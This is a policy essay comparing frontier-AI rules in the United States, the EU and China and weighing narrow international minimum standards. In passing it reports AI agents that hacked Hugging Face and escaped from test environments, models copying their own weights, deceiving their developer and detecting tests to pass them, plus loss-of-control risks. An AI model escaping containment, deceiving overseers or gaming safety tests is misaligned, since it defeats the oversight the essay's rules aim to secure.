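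A federal agency could use its extra capacity to improve audits. Under the new Illinois law, AI companies will pay their own auditors, and there are few requirements for what an audit must include. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum requirements and revoke the licences of those who approve everything. It could also set a minimum quality for published risk frameworks. xAI, for example, complies with California's law by describing its precautions in cursory terms, and the state can do little about it.

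This argument depends on who runs the agency. The June draft put the Commerce Department in charge, although Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. The draft also left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate.

Supporters of state laws reply that states have acted while Congress has not. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as laboratories of democracy. Their strictest proposals failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law, so Congress can see what is politically possible. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the minimum standard for state legislation into a maximum. Anthropic took a middle position. Quartz (2026) reports that the company wanted state rules to remain unless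 Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal.

Bullock admired the draft's federal rules but thought its preemption of state laws would make it harmful overall. He was most concerned that it would block laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029, as the risks became harder to deny. Courts might also read the preemption broadly. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, courts could strike down a state law about chatbots for children if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models.

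The July revision addresses much of this, because states lose only the powers that the federal government takes up. That seems a reasonable trade for frontier models, which few states have the staff to examine. Congress would still need to keep its rules up to date, and its record on AI gives little reason to expect that it will. An expiry date like the one in the June draft would at least force Congress to revisit the issue.

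Despite the fight, American lawmakers seem close to agreeing that companies should disclose their risks, but far from agreeing that an official should be able to stop a release. Bullock notes that the June draft took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California's law, and that the New York and Illinois laws are substantially identical on this point. But Democrats govern all three states, and the Republicans who support the FRONTIER Act do not have to accept the stronger powers in the Senate draft.

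### Camps that cross party lines

Democrats generally want stricter AI rules than Republicans, but both parties are divided (Touchberry, 2026, *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*). In September, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their joint AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

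Democrats are keener than Republicans on regulating AI, but they had less trust in the United States to do it. In a Pew survey from March 2025, 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the country to regulate AI, compared with 54% of Republicans. The most likely reason is that Trump had just taken office, and the figures might reverse under a Democratic president. Distrust is widespread across the public as a whole. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports these figures and cites a later Pew report in which 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% said the same about companies developing it responsibly.

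*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The polls do not clearly show what voters want Congress to do about frontier models, since a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion on testing models for biological-weapons risks.

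Many people in the AI industry want more regulation than the White House does. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. It also suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

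David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The worry is reasonable, because a company that helps design a test can design one it already passes. But the proposed wait would mainly affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It would have had little reason to do that if it only wanted to burden its rivals.

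Some people who want strict regulation share Sacks's suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Sacks and Karpf would probably disagree about most bills in Congress, but both objections would be weaker if government officials wrote the tests and companies had no say in what score counts as failing.

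The administration is divided too. After Mythos, senior officials talked about balancing innovation with safety and considered a licensing system like the one for new medicines. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump remained opposed to regulation. Yet on 12 June his administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime. The administration imposed the restriction abruptly, without a law written for the purpose or a set procedure for the company to defend itself.

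### The European dispute over delay

The EU has a single AI Act, but its member governments disagreed about it before it became law. In a joint paper circulated in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy called for codes of conduct rather than binding rules for the models that underlie many AI products. France and Germany both had young companies building such models. The European Parliament wanted binding duties, and the final Act contains them.

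The next dispute was over when the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, should take effect. They were due to apply in August 2026, but businesses and several governments wanted to postpone them. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, said in July that there would be no pause. But in November it proposed a delay in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

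The Commission wanted the rules to start once the standards were available, and no later than December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The member states and the Parliament accepted the extra time but wanted fixed dates, and their negotiators reached a deal in May 2026. Civil society groups saw the changes as a retreat under pressure from industry. Their criticism had some merit, but companies would struggle to follow unfinished standards.

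The delay left frontier developers' duties in place, so it is better evidence that the EU struggles to keep to a timetable than that its members have changed their minds about the most capable models. Even with shared institutions, EU governments took years to agree on the rules and then reopened part of them before that part took effect.

### Development and security in Beijing

China's leaders do not need an opposition party's votes, but the country's ministries, companies and scholars still press for different policies. The official formula gives equal weight to development and security, so people with different priorities can support it.

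China's rules on generative AI show these priorities competing. In April 2023, its internet regulator published a draft that would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data. Companies would also have had three months to retrain any model that produced forbidden content so that it did not do so again. Seven agencies, including the state planning commission and the ministries for science and industry, issued the final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that July. They instead asked companies to take effective steps to improve their training data, dropped the three-month deadline and exempted research that companies do not offer to the public.

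Matt Sheehan, in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), argues that the Chinese government tightens control when it is confident about the country's AI industry and relaxes it when it fears falling behind. Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), finds that the state often enforces strict-looking rules leniently because it also wants the industry to grow. China's cabinet planned to submit a general AI law in both 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 it planned only further work on legislation.

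Foreigners can see the results of these debates more easily than the debates themselves. An American negotiator can count votes in the Senate, but a Chinese official's claim that the security services will never accept foreign inspectors is much harder to check.

### What a foreign government can count on

Putnam distinguished between a government that chooses to break its word and one that cannot get its promise approved at home. The second can happen even when all the negotiators are sincere. Countries that deal with the United States have reason to fear both. Biden's officials signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, for instance, but Trump's administration has since rejected global governance of AI. A formal treaty under the US Constitution needs 67 votes in the Senate, so even a party with 56 seats would need 11 more.

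Presidents who cannot get those votes tend to promise what they can deliver alone, as in both of this autumn's agreements with China. Trump can set up an incident channel by instructing officials and keep humans involved in military decisions by instructing the armed forces. He could not as easily promise that every American developer will pass a safety test before release, because no federal law requires one. Export controls can block a particular model, as they did with Fable 5, but Washington can use them without warning, so other governments may reasonably see them as a threat to their access.

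Doubts about the next government can undo an agreement even if both sides trust the current one. In the assurance game of the previous section, a country restrained its developers only if it was more than two-thirds confident that its rival would do the same. Suppose China is 90% confident that Trump's administration would keep a promise of restraint, and 70% confident that the next administration would then continue it. China's confidence that both would keep the promise is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. That is below two-thirds, so China will race if it needs the promise to last through both administrations.

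The same vetoes that make an agreement hard to reach can protect it afterwards. *Veto Players* (George Tsebelis, 2002) shows that policy becomes harder to change as more actors have to consent. *Democratic Commitments* (Lisa Martin, 2000) argues that legislatures make international promises more credible when they take part in making them. By contrast, China's leaders can commit quickly but can also change course with little public warning. A foreign government that wants a lasting American commitment should therefore probably prefer a modest testing requirement passed by Congress to an ambitious one that depends on a president's signature.

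## How national rules differ and what the differences cause

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so American developers get their legal duties from the states and foreign governments. Suppose an American company with $10 billion in annual revenue plans to release a frontier model as a chatbot in the EU, China and the United States in January 2027. The company trained the model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, enough for every law in the table to apply. The Chinese release is the least realistic part, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China.

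| | EU | China | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before or at release | Assess and reduce severe risks; report to the AI Office | Pass a security assessment and register | Publish a risk framework and a transparency report | As in California, plus a disclosure statement to the state | As in New York |
| What the public sees | A summary of the training data; risk summaries only where necessary | Labels on AI-made content; a registration number | The framework and summaries of risk assessments | As in California | As in California |
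| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 4 hours for larger cybersecurity incidents; "promptly" for illegal content | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As in New York |
| Who checks | The EU's AI Office | The national internet regulator | The state emergency office and attorney general | A new office in the financial regulator, and the attorney general | The emergency agency and attorney general; outside auditors from 2028 |
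| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As in New York |

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission defines as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. Companies that develop these models must assess and reduce these risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes one way to do this. A company following the code finalizes its risk-management framework at least two weeks before release. It then carries out a full risk assessment and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using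 criteria it wrote itself.

The AI Office receives a detailed Model Report by the day of release. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to finish the full one, so officials may see some of the evidence only after the model's release. The public sees less than officials do. The company must publish a summary of its training data, but the code asks for public summaries of the framework and the Model Report only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

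The July 2026 amendments to the Act, which followed the dispute over delay, left these duties in place, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them against new models in August 2026 and will gain it for older models in August 2027, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The postponed high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as an employer screening job applicants with the chatbot, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also gave providers of older generative systems until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial.

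The EU has by far the largest fines. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the company in the example could pay up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $300 million. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model, so the EU can legally stop a release even though companies do not need permission for one.

### What China requires

In China, a company needs something close to permission to launch a general chatbot. The 2023 *Interim Measures* require a security assessment and a filing for any public service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers all such chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, treats registration as a condition of launch and publishes lists of registered services.

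The assessment mostly concerns what the model writes. Under technical requirements from 2024, which later became a national standard, companies must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The questions cover 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination and copyright infringement. China has therefore set a passing score, which no AI summit has done. But the 2024 document sets none for the dangers that worry the other governments most. It only asks companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons.

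China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025. The company must put a visible label on text, images, audio and video that could pass for human work, and add a hidden one to the file's metadata. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop the output, retrain the model and promptly tell the authorities. Separate rules give most network operators four hours to report a larger cybersecurity incident. The top fine under the Cybersecurity Law is small for a company this size, so the company would probably worry more about the regulator suspending its service.

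### What three American states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), as does Illinois's SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three laws follow the same core template.

New York's law, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, shows how the template works. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model's weights. Before or at each release, it must also publish a transparency report, including summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may remove trade secrets and security details if it explains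 why.

New York's law sets no waiting period or failing score, and no official decides whether a model is safe enough. But the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. Each company therefore writes the safety standard that the state enforces, which gives it a reason to promise as little as possible.

The states differ most over incident reporting and audits. California allows 15 days to report an incident, according to JD Supra. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the limit in Illinois and New York as 72 hours. Illinois will also require an annual independent audit from January 2028, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

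The short American deadlines are less strict than they look, because they apply to few events. New York requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. The EU's code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights to another computer, whether or not anyone is hurt. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July injured nobody, but the EU's code would probably have required a report. In New York, it would have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which lawyers could dispute.

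### Conflicts and mere differences

Two rules conflict only if a company cannot obey both. By that test, most of the differences in the table are not conflicts. A company can meet every incident deadline by following the shortest one that applies, and it can add both Chinese and European labels to the same image. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while the American states' rules start at 10²⁶. A developer can satisfy both by treating any model above the lower figure as covered everywhere.

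Rules on political content come closer to a real conflict. A chatbot that follows Chinese censorship rules would have trouble meeting a 2025 American executive order directing federal agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A company that runs the model on its own servers can avoid this problem by giving Chinese and American users different versions, but a company that releases a single set of downloadable weights cannot.

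The most serious conflicts are over foreign officials' access to models and data. The European Commission can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. But American export controls can forbid a company to give foreigners access, as happened to Anthropic in June when Washington applied them to Fable 5. Chinese law also bars companies from handing data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without approval. The EU's code partly addresses this by letting companies redact a Model Report where national security law requires it. A company that still could not satisfy both governments would have to leave one of the markets.

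These conflicts are few, but they arise where governments would need to cooperate to check each other's models. The far more common differences in paperwork are annoying but do much less harm to safety.

### Do companies move to weaker rules?

Faveri and colleagues list "regulatory venue shopping" by multinational companies among the problems that more consistent rules could reduce. But moving its headquarters would achieve little for a frontier developer. New York's law covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, and the EU's applies to models on the European market wherever the developer is based. To escape these laws, a company would also have to stop serving customers in those places. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco now that California's law is in force, but this is only weak evidence that developers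 won't relocate, because the law requires little that the two companies were not already doing.

Arbitrage is easier with models that have no customers. The EU's Act mostly does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, and China's measures exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. A developer could therefore run a dangerous model for months inside a laboratory in a country with no rules. California and New York do cover internal use, but mainly through risk summaries that the developer sends to the state every three months. This gap matters in practice, since the July escape began in test environments.

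The best evidence that companies will move to avoid a very burdensome rule is that Chinese companies rented computing power abroad to get around the American chip ban. They had much more at stake than the cost of a transparency report. Regulatory arbitrage may therefore be rare today partly because the rules are mild, and it could become common if a country began to block releases.

Companies also respond to strict rules by withholding products. In 2024, Meta said it would not release its next image-capable models in the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. Withholding a hosted model protects Europeans from its dangers but also denies them its benefits. The protection is much weaker if anyone elsewhere can download the model and misuse it against them.

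### Are the rules getting weaker?

Several governments have softened their rules or proposals. California's governor vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a California Assembly analysis describes its successor, SB 53, as "much narrower" and very light-touch. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text contains no such ban. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the state also cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. It also used to require companies to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now asks them only to support that understanding.

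This would be a race to the bottom only if each government were weakening its rules because others had weaker ones. New York comes closest, since it replaced a threshold based on computing power with California's revenue threshold and set new fines close to California's. The European Union blamed its changes on late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, but European politicians also worry about falling behind the United States, so competition probably played some part.

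Other changes made the rules stricter. New York kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's, and Illinois copied the shorter deadline and added audits. In May 2026, before New York's new law had taken effect, state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced two bills to tighten it. *Senate Bill 10373* (2026) concerns outside verification of developers' compliance, and *Senate Bill 10456* (2026) would set minimum standards for their frameworks. The EU's amendments also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and gave the AI Office the power to inspect premises and impose daily penalties on companies that build AI products on their own general-purpose models.

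Together, these laws look more like convergence than collapse. Legislators have kept disclosure requirements and made them somewhat stricter, but have dropped the powers that would let a state stop a dangerous model. This compromise is fairly stable for companies, but it would be a poor one if disclosure revealed a danger that no American state had the power to act on.

### The Brussels effect

A strict rule can also spread beyond the place that adopted it. When the EU required phones to use the same charging port, Apple changed its iPhones everywhere because making a separate European phone was not worth it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she argues that it requires a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, a regulated target that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, and a product that is costly to make in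 different versions for different places.

Frontier AI meets the last condition only in part. A company trains a model once, at enormous cost, so a rule about training or testing for biological risk is likely to affect the version that everyone uses. But companies can cheaply vary labels and content filters by country. If this is right, the EU's rules on risk assessment should spread more easily than its rules on marking AI-generated images.

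There are some signs that the EU's rules could shape standards elsewhere. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would treat a developer as having met the bill's safety-protocol and transparency requirements if it agreed to be bound by the EU's. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the EU's code may indicate which practices shape expectations for frontier AI worldwide. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter called it a possible starting point for global standards.

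However, it is hard to tell how much of the resemblance comes from the EU's influence. New York's legislature wrote in its law that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The EU and the states may both have copied the companies' existing practice, rather than the states adopting a strict European rule. Within the United States, California's influence is much easier to see than the EU's, since New York and Illinois modeled their laws on California's.

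A country's rules can spread abroad whether or not they are strict or good for safety. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives more often than American models did. If Chinese content rules contributed to this, they now affect people in countries that never adopted them.

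### The cost of complying several times

Companies complain about having to follow many different rules. Faveri and colleagues cite databases of more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 international standards related to it. They report that companies are unsure which ones to follow, whether local rules apply to them and whom to hire to check their compliance.

Most of those documents have little to do with frontier safety, and the company in the example faces only five main sets of rules. Its compliance costs depend mainly on whether it has to repeat the testing. Suppose a set of dangerous-capability tests costs $5 million and the paperwork for each jurisdiction costs $200,000. The company pays $6 million if all five jurisdictions accept the same tests and $26 million if each requires its own. Even $26 million is about a quarter of one per cent of its revenue.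 Delay could cost it more, especially if the tests have to run one after another.

American states have so far required little duplicate reporting. New York accepts a report that a developer publishes as part of a larger document, such as the "system card" that companies already release with a model. Even with a common template, a company still has to file separately with different agencies. In New York, it must also renew its disclosure statement every two years and help pay for the office that oversees it.

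Compliance work can become a safety problem if it takes up scarce experts' time. A specialist who rewrites the same risk assessment for five regulators has less time to look for new risks. This affects smaller developers more, though the states' main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. The EU sets its threshold mainly by computing power, so its rules could cover many more companies as training gets cheaper. The code's drafters assumed that its systemic-risk duties would apply to between 5 and 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

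### When partial coverage helps

How much a safeguard helps before every country has adopted it depends on how the danger arises.

Suppose each of three countries has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a safeguard cuts this to 1%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster when k countries have the safeguard is

1 − 0.99ᵏ × 0.90³⁻ᵏ.

Now suppose instead that one attacker looks for the country with the weakest safeguards. The attacker has a 10% chance of success there, or 1% if all three countries are protected.

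| Countries with the safeguard | Chance of disaster, independent risks | Chance of disaster, one attacker who picks the weakest country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 10% |
| 2 | 11.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1% |

When the risks are independent, two countries can remove well over half of the danger without the third, but they achieve nothing against the attacker until the third joins.

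Accidents at AI companies resemble the independent case. An AI agent might escape during testing, or thieves might steal a model from a careless developer. Each developer that improves its containment or security removes one source of danger, even if the harm would have crossed borders. Failures of AI systems in hospitals or power grids also resemble the independent case. So does loss of control over a very capable model, as long as each developer has a separate chance of causing it.

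A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen can choose the most permissive model, especially if that model can be downloaded. New York's law and the EU's Act both cover developers that publish a powerful model's weights. China's *Interim Measures* regulate services for the public in mainland China, so they might not cover a company that published weights only for users abroad. Fraudsters can also choose the most permissive model, but a company that hosts its own model can close their accounts.

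The attacker column assumes that the three countries' models are equally useful. If the country without safeguards is a year behind, the attacker has to wait a year or settle for a worse model, and governments can use the time to stockpile vaccines or repair software. Partial coverage then delays the danger but does not remove it. *California SB 53* (2025) recognises this in its findings, which warn that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation.

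The countries' risks can also stop being independent if safeguards slow some countries and encourage the others to race. With two countries protected, the third country's risk would have to rise from 10% to about 26% before the total returned to 27.1%. With only one protected, the risk in each of the other two would have to rise to just over 14%. It therefore takes a much smaller rise in risk elsewhere to cancel the benefit when one country acts alone than when two act together. This is a reason for the United States and China to act together, since a large rise in risk seems least likely in countries without frontier developers.

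Few real dangers fit one column perfectly, but the distinction suggests that a government should regulate laboratory security and testing without waiting for other countries. It has a much stronger reason to seek wide agreement on the release of model weights that could help someone make a weapon.

### Experiments and shared mistakes

Different rules let governments learn from each other. The EU wrote duties that depended on technical standards, but the standards were late, so other countries now know to finish the standards first. Illinois will learn whether yearly audits find anything that company reports miss. From January 2028, New York's new office must produce a yearly report on safety incidents, which could help show whether the state's definition of an incident is too narrow.

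These experiments will be less informative than they sound, because the same few companies are subject to all of them. A developer that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours has little reason to take the 15 days California allows. If it improves its safety practices to satisfy an Illinois auditor, Californians benefit too, and nobody can compare audited developers with similar unaudited ones. Legislators also cannot learn much by counting catastrophes, because they hope there will be none.

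The other advantage of diversity is that governments do not all make the same mistake. Suppose each of three countries has a test that misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. All three miss it only 0.8% of the time if the tests fail independently, but 20% of the time if the countries all use the same test. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly detect tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a developer could train a dangerous model, even unintentionally, to pass the one test that every country used.

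Independent tests also make it more likely that a safe model will fail somewhere. If each test wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time, at least one of the three will fail it 14.3% of the time. The extra chance of catching a dangerous model is of limited use if the other two governments ignore the result and leave the model on sale. Diverse tests therefore work best when governments share their findings and take a failure in another country's test seriously.

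The *International AI Safety Report* recommends no policy, but its evidence gives reasons for both common rules and different national ones. Bengio and colleagues find that most risk management is still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn it into law, which leaves gaps that coordination could close. But the "evidence dilemma" they describe is more serious for an international rule than for a national one. If governments act together too early, they may all entrench the same ineffective measure, and removing it would take another round of negotiations.

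A common rule would also burden countries differently. In some countries more than half of the population uses AI, according to the report, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. A rule that delayed new models would do more short-term harm to countries where AI is widely used, but countries where few people use it might resent the rule more if it seemed to keep them behind. Both groups would be exposed to a pathogen that someone had designed with a model from a country outside the agreement.

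## Agreeing on a minimum without agreeing on the reasons

Governments that disagree about most AI rules could still adopt a minimum standard for the few dangers that no country can keep out on its own. They would not need to agree on the reasons. One government might forbid AI companies to help anyone make biological weapons because it holds human life sacred, and another because an epidemic would ruin its economy. Philosophers and legal scholars have each described this kind of agreement, but they differ on what it requires of the parties.

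### Overlapping consensus and incompletely theorised agreement

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that reasonable people in a free society would always disagree about religion and morality. He argued that they could still live together on fair terms if they reached an overlapping consensus, in which they all support the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. A Christian may support freedom of worship because they believe forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because they believe people should run their own lives. Rawls distinguished this from a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it suits its interests. People in an overlapping consensus keep to the principles even when they become more powerful, because they believe in them.

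*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) applies Rawls's idea to the principles that AI systems themselves should follow, with human rights as the main candidate. Some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, others because they see rights as a contract between state and citizen, and others because rights have a good record of promoting welfare. But duties not to harm people, which have wide support, leave many questions open. Duties to provide people with goods and services would give designers more guidance, though they have much less support.

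Gabriel suspects that some of the terms in the shared principles Jobin and colleagues found in AI guidelines are "placeholders" that conceal disagreement. A real consensus would have to include different cultures, give concrete guidance and keep people's support once they had seen it in practice. Gabriel concluded in 2020 that it might be premature to talk of one. Most of the statements that governments have signed since then give too little guidance to meet these conditions.

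The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges often agree on who should win a case while disagreeing about the legal theory behind the decision. He called this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which the parties agree on a particular action or rule without agreeing on the reasons for it.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends such agreements for AI policy when the underlying disagreement looks intractable and the parties urgently need to deal with a practical problem they share. A disagreement, whether about ethics or uncertain science, counts as intractable if nobody is likely to settle it soon or if there is too little time to argue it through. Disputes between governments over AI seem to meet both conditions, although a government that thinks the dangers are remote would deny the urgency.

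Stix and Maas were writing about two camps of researchers, one worried about AI's present harms and the other about its long-term dangers. Unlike researchers who jointly recommend a policy, a government that signs an AI agreement may have a great deal to gain by secretly breaking it.

An overlapping consensus requires each party to have a moral reason for supporting a principle, whereas an incompletely theorised agreement requires only that the parties accept a rule. The same text can involve both. Gabriel looks to human rights for an overlapping consensus, and Stix and Maas credit incompletely theorised agreement with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. For the United States and China, a shared rule is the more realistic aim. But if both kept it purely out of self-interest, it would also be a modus vivendi and could collapse when their interests changed.

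### The argument for a narrow rule

The case for a minimum standard between rivals has three premises:

- Some outcomes are bad for every government.
- A narrow rule can prevent them.
- Each government can check whether the others comply.

The argument that rivals can keep the rule without trusting each other needs a fourth premise, that a government expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. Otherwise, a government that fears the outcome the rule is meant to prevent, and knows its rivals could catch it cheating, might still cheat because nobody would punish it.

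GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) offers evidence for the first premise. It finds that policymakers in very different political systems worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that their operators cannot control. It calls these the risks "nobody disputes", but also says that loss of control is the most debated. Governments also hack and manipulate each other, so many would like to stop rivals from using AI for these purposes while continuing to do so themselves. The premise is therefore strongest for outcomes that would also hurt whoever caused them.

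Even countries with common ground may not cooperate. According to an article in China-US Focus, Washington and Beijing first ask whether any joint initiative would help the other side.

### Human control of nuclear launch

In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, as quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The first premise clearly holds here, because a country whose faulty software launched a missile at a nuclear power could expect a missile in return.

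The second premise is weaker. A president who has ten minutes to decide, and whose only information comes from an AI early-warning system, may simply approve what the system recommends. The rule would prevent more accidents if it also covered the software that detects attacks and applied to more than two of the nine nuclear-armed countries.

The third premise fails almost completely, since no government will let a rival inspect the software that controls its nuclear weapons. The rule can probably hold anyway because neither side gains much by breaking it. A government would be tempted to break it mainly out of fear that a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they ordered a response, since an automatic system could still launch one. Governments can reduce that temptation by protecting their leaders and hiding some of their weapons in submarines.

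The broader Shenzhen understanding on military AI will be harder to keep. Bessent insisted that it had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne, but an army whose drones wait for human approval may lose to one whose drones do not.

### No help with biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every country since 2004 to have laws that keep such weapons from terrorists. In May 2026, Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced AI models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, GCSP reports.

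The convention's history gives reason to doubt the first premise. The Soviet Union helped found the convention and then secretly ran the world's largest biological weapons programme. The convention had no inspectors to detect the programme, and talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The Soviet government evidently did not think its own biological weapons were bad for it. Governments agree much more firmly that terrorists should not have such weapons, so a minimum standard should start there.

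A narrow rule might require developers to test models for this danger and hold back any that fail. It would not have to prevent every dangerous answer, because an attacker still has to make the pathogen. One safeguard at that later stage is for companies that sell made-to-order DNA and RNA to screen their orders. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* finds that the convention and Resolution 1540 already provide a legal basis for this screening and need only a clarification that they require it. But countries may struggle to agree even on that, and attackers could turn to a single unregulated supplier. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise argues that better physical security at biological laboratories has to be global, with the United States and China laying the foundation.

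Compliance with this rule is easier to check than with the other two, at least for publicly released models. China does not need American permission to test a model that anyone can download, and it could probably get access to most commercial ones. Testing can catch violations but cannot prove compliance, because a model may have dangerous abilities that testers fail to bring out. Outsiders also cannot test models that companies or armies keep to themselves.

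### Limits on AI that improves itself

Every government would be worse off if an AI system escaped human control and kept making itself more capable. But the research that might lead to this could also produce better medicines, weapons and AI models. Governments therefore compete in this research even though they all fear a loss of control, and those that think it unlikely have little reason to stop.

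A narrow rule is also hard to write. Developers already use AI to speed up their own research, so a ban on all AI-assisted AI development would outlaw much of their daily work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a much broader agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, ban dangerous research and keep today's safe applications available. The coalition would have chips switched off if inspectors could not adequately check how they were used.

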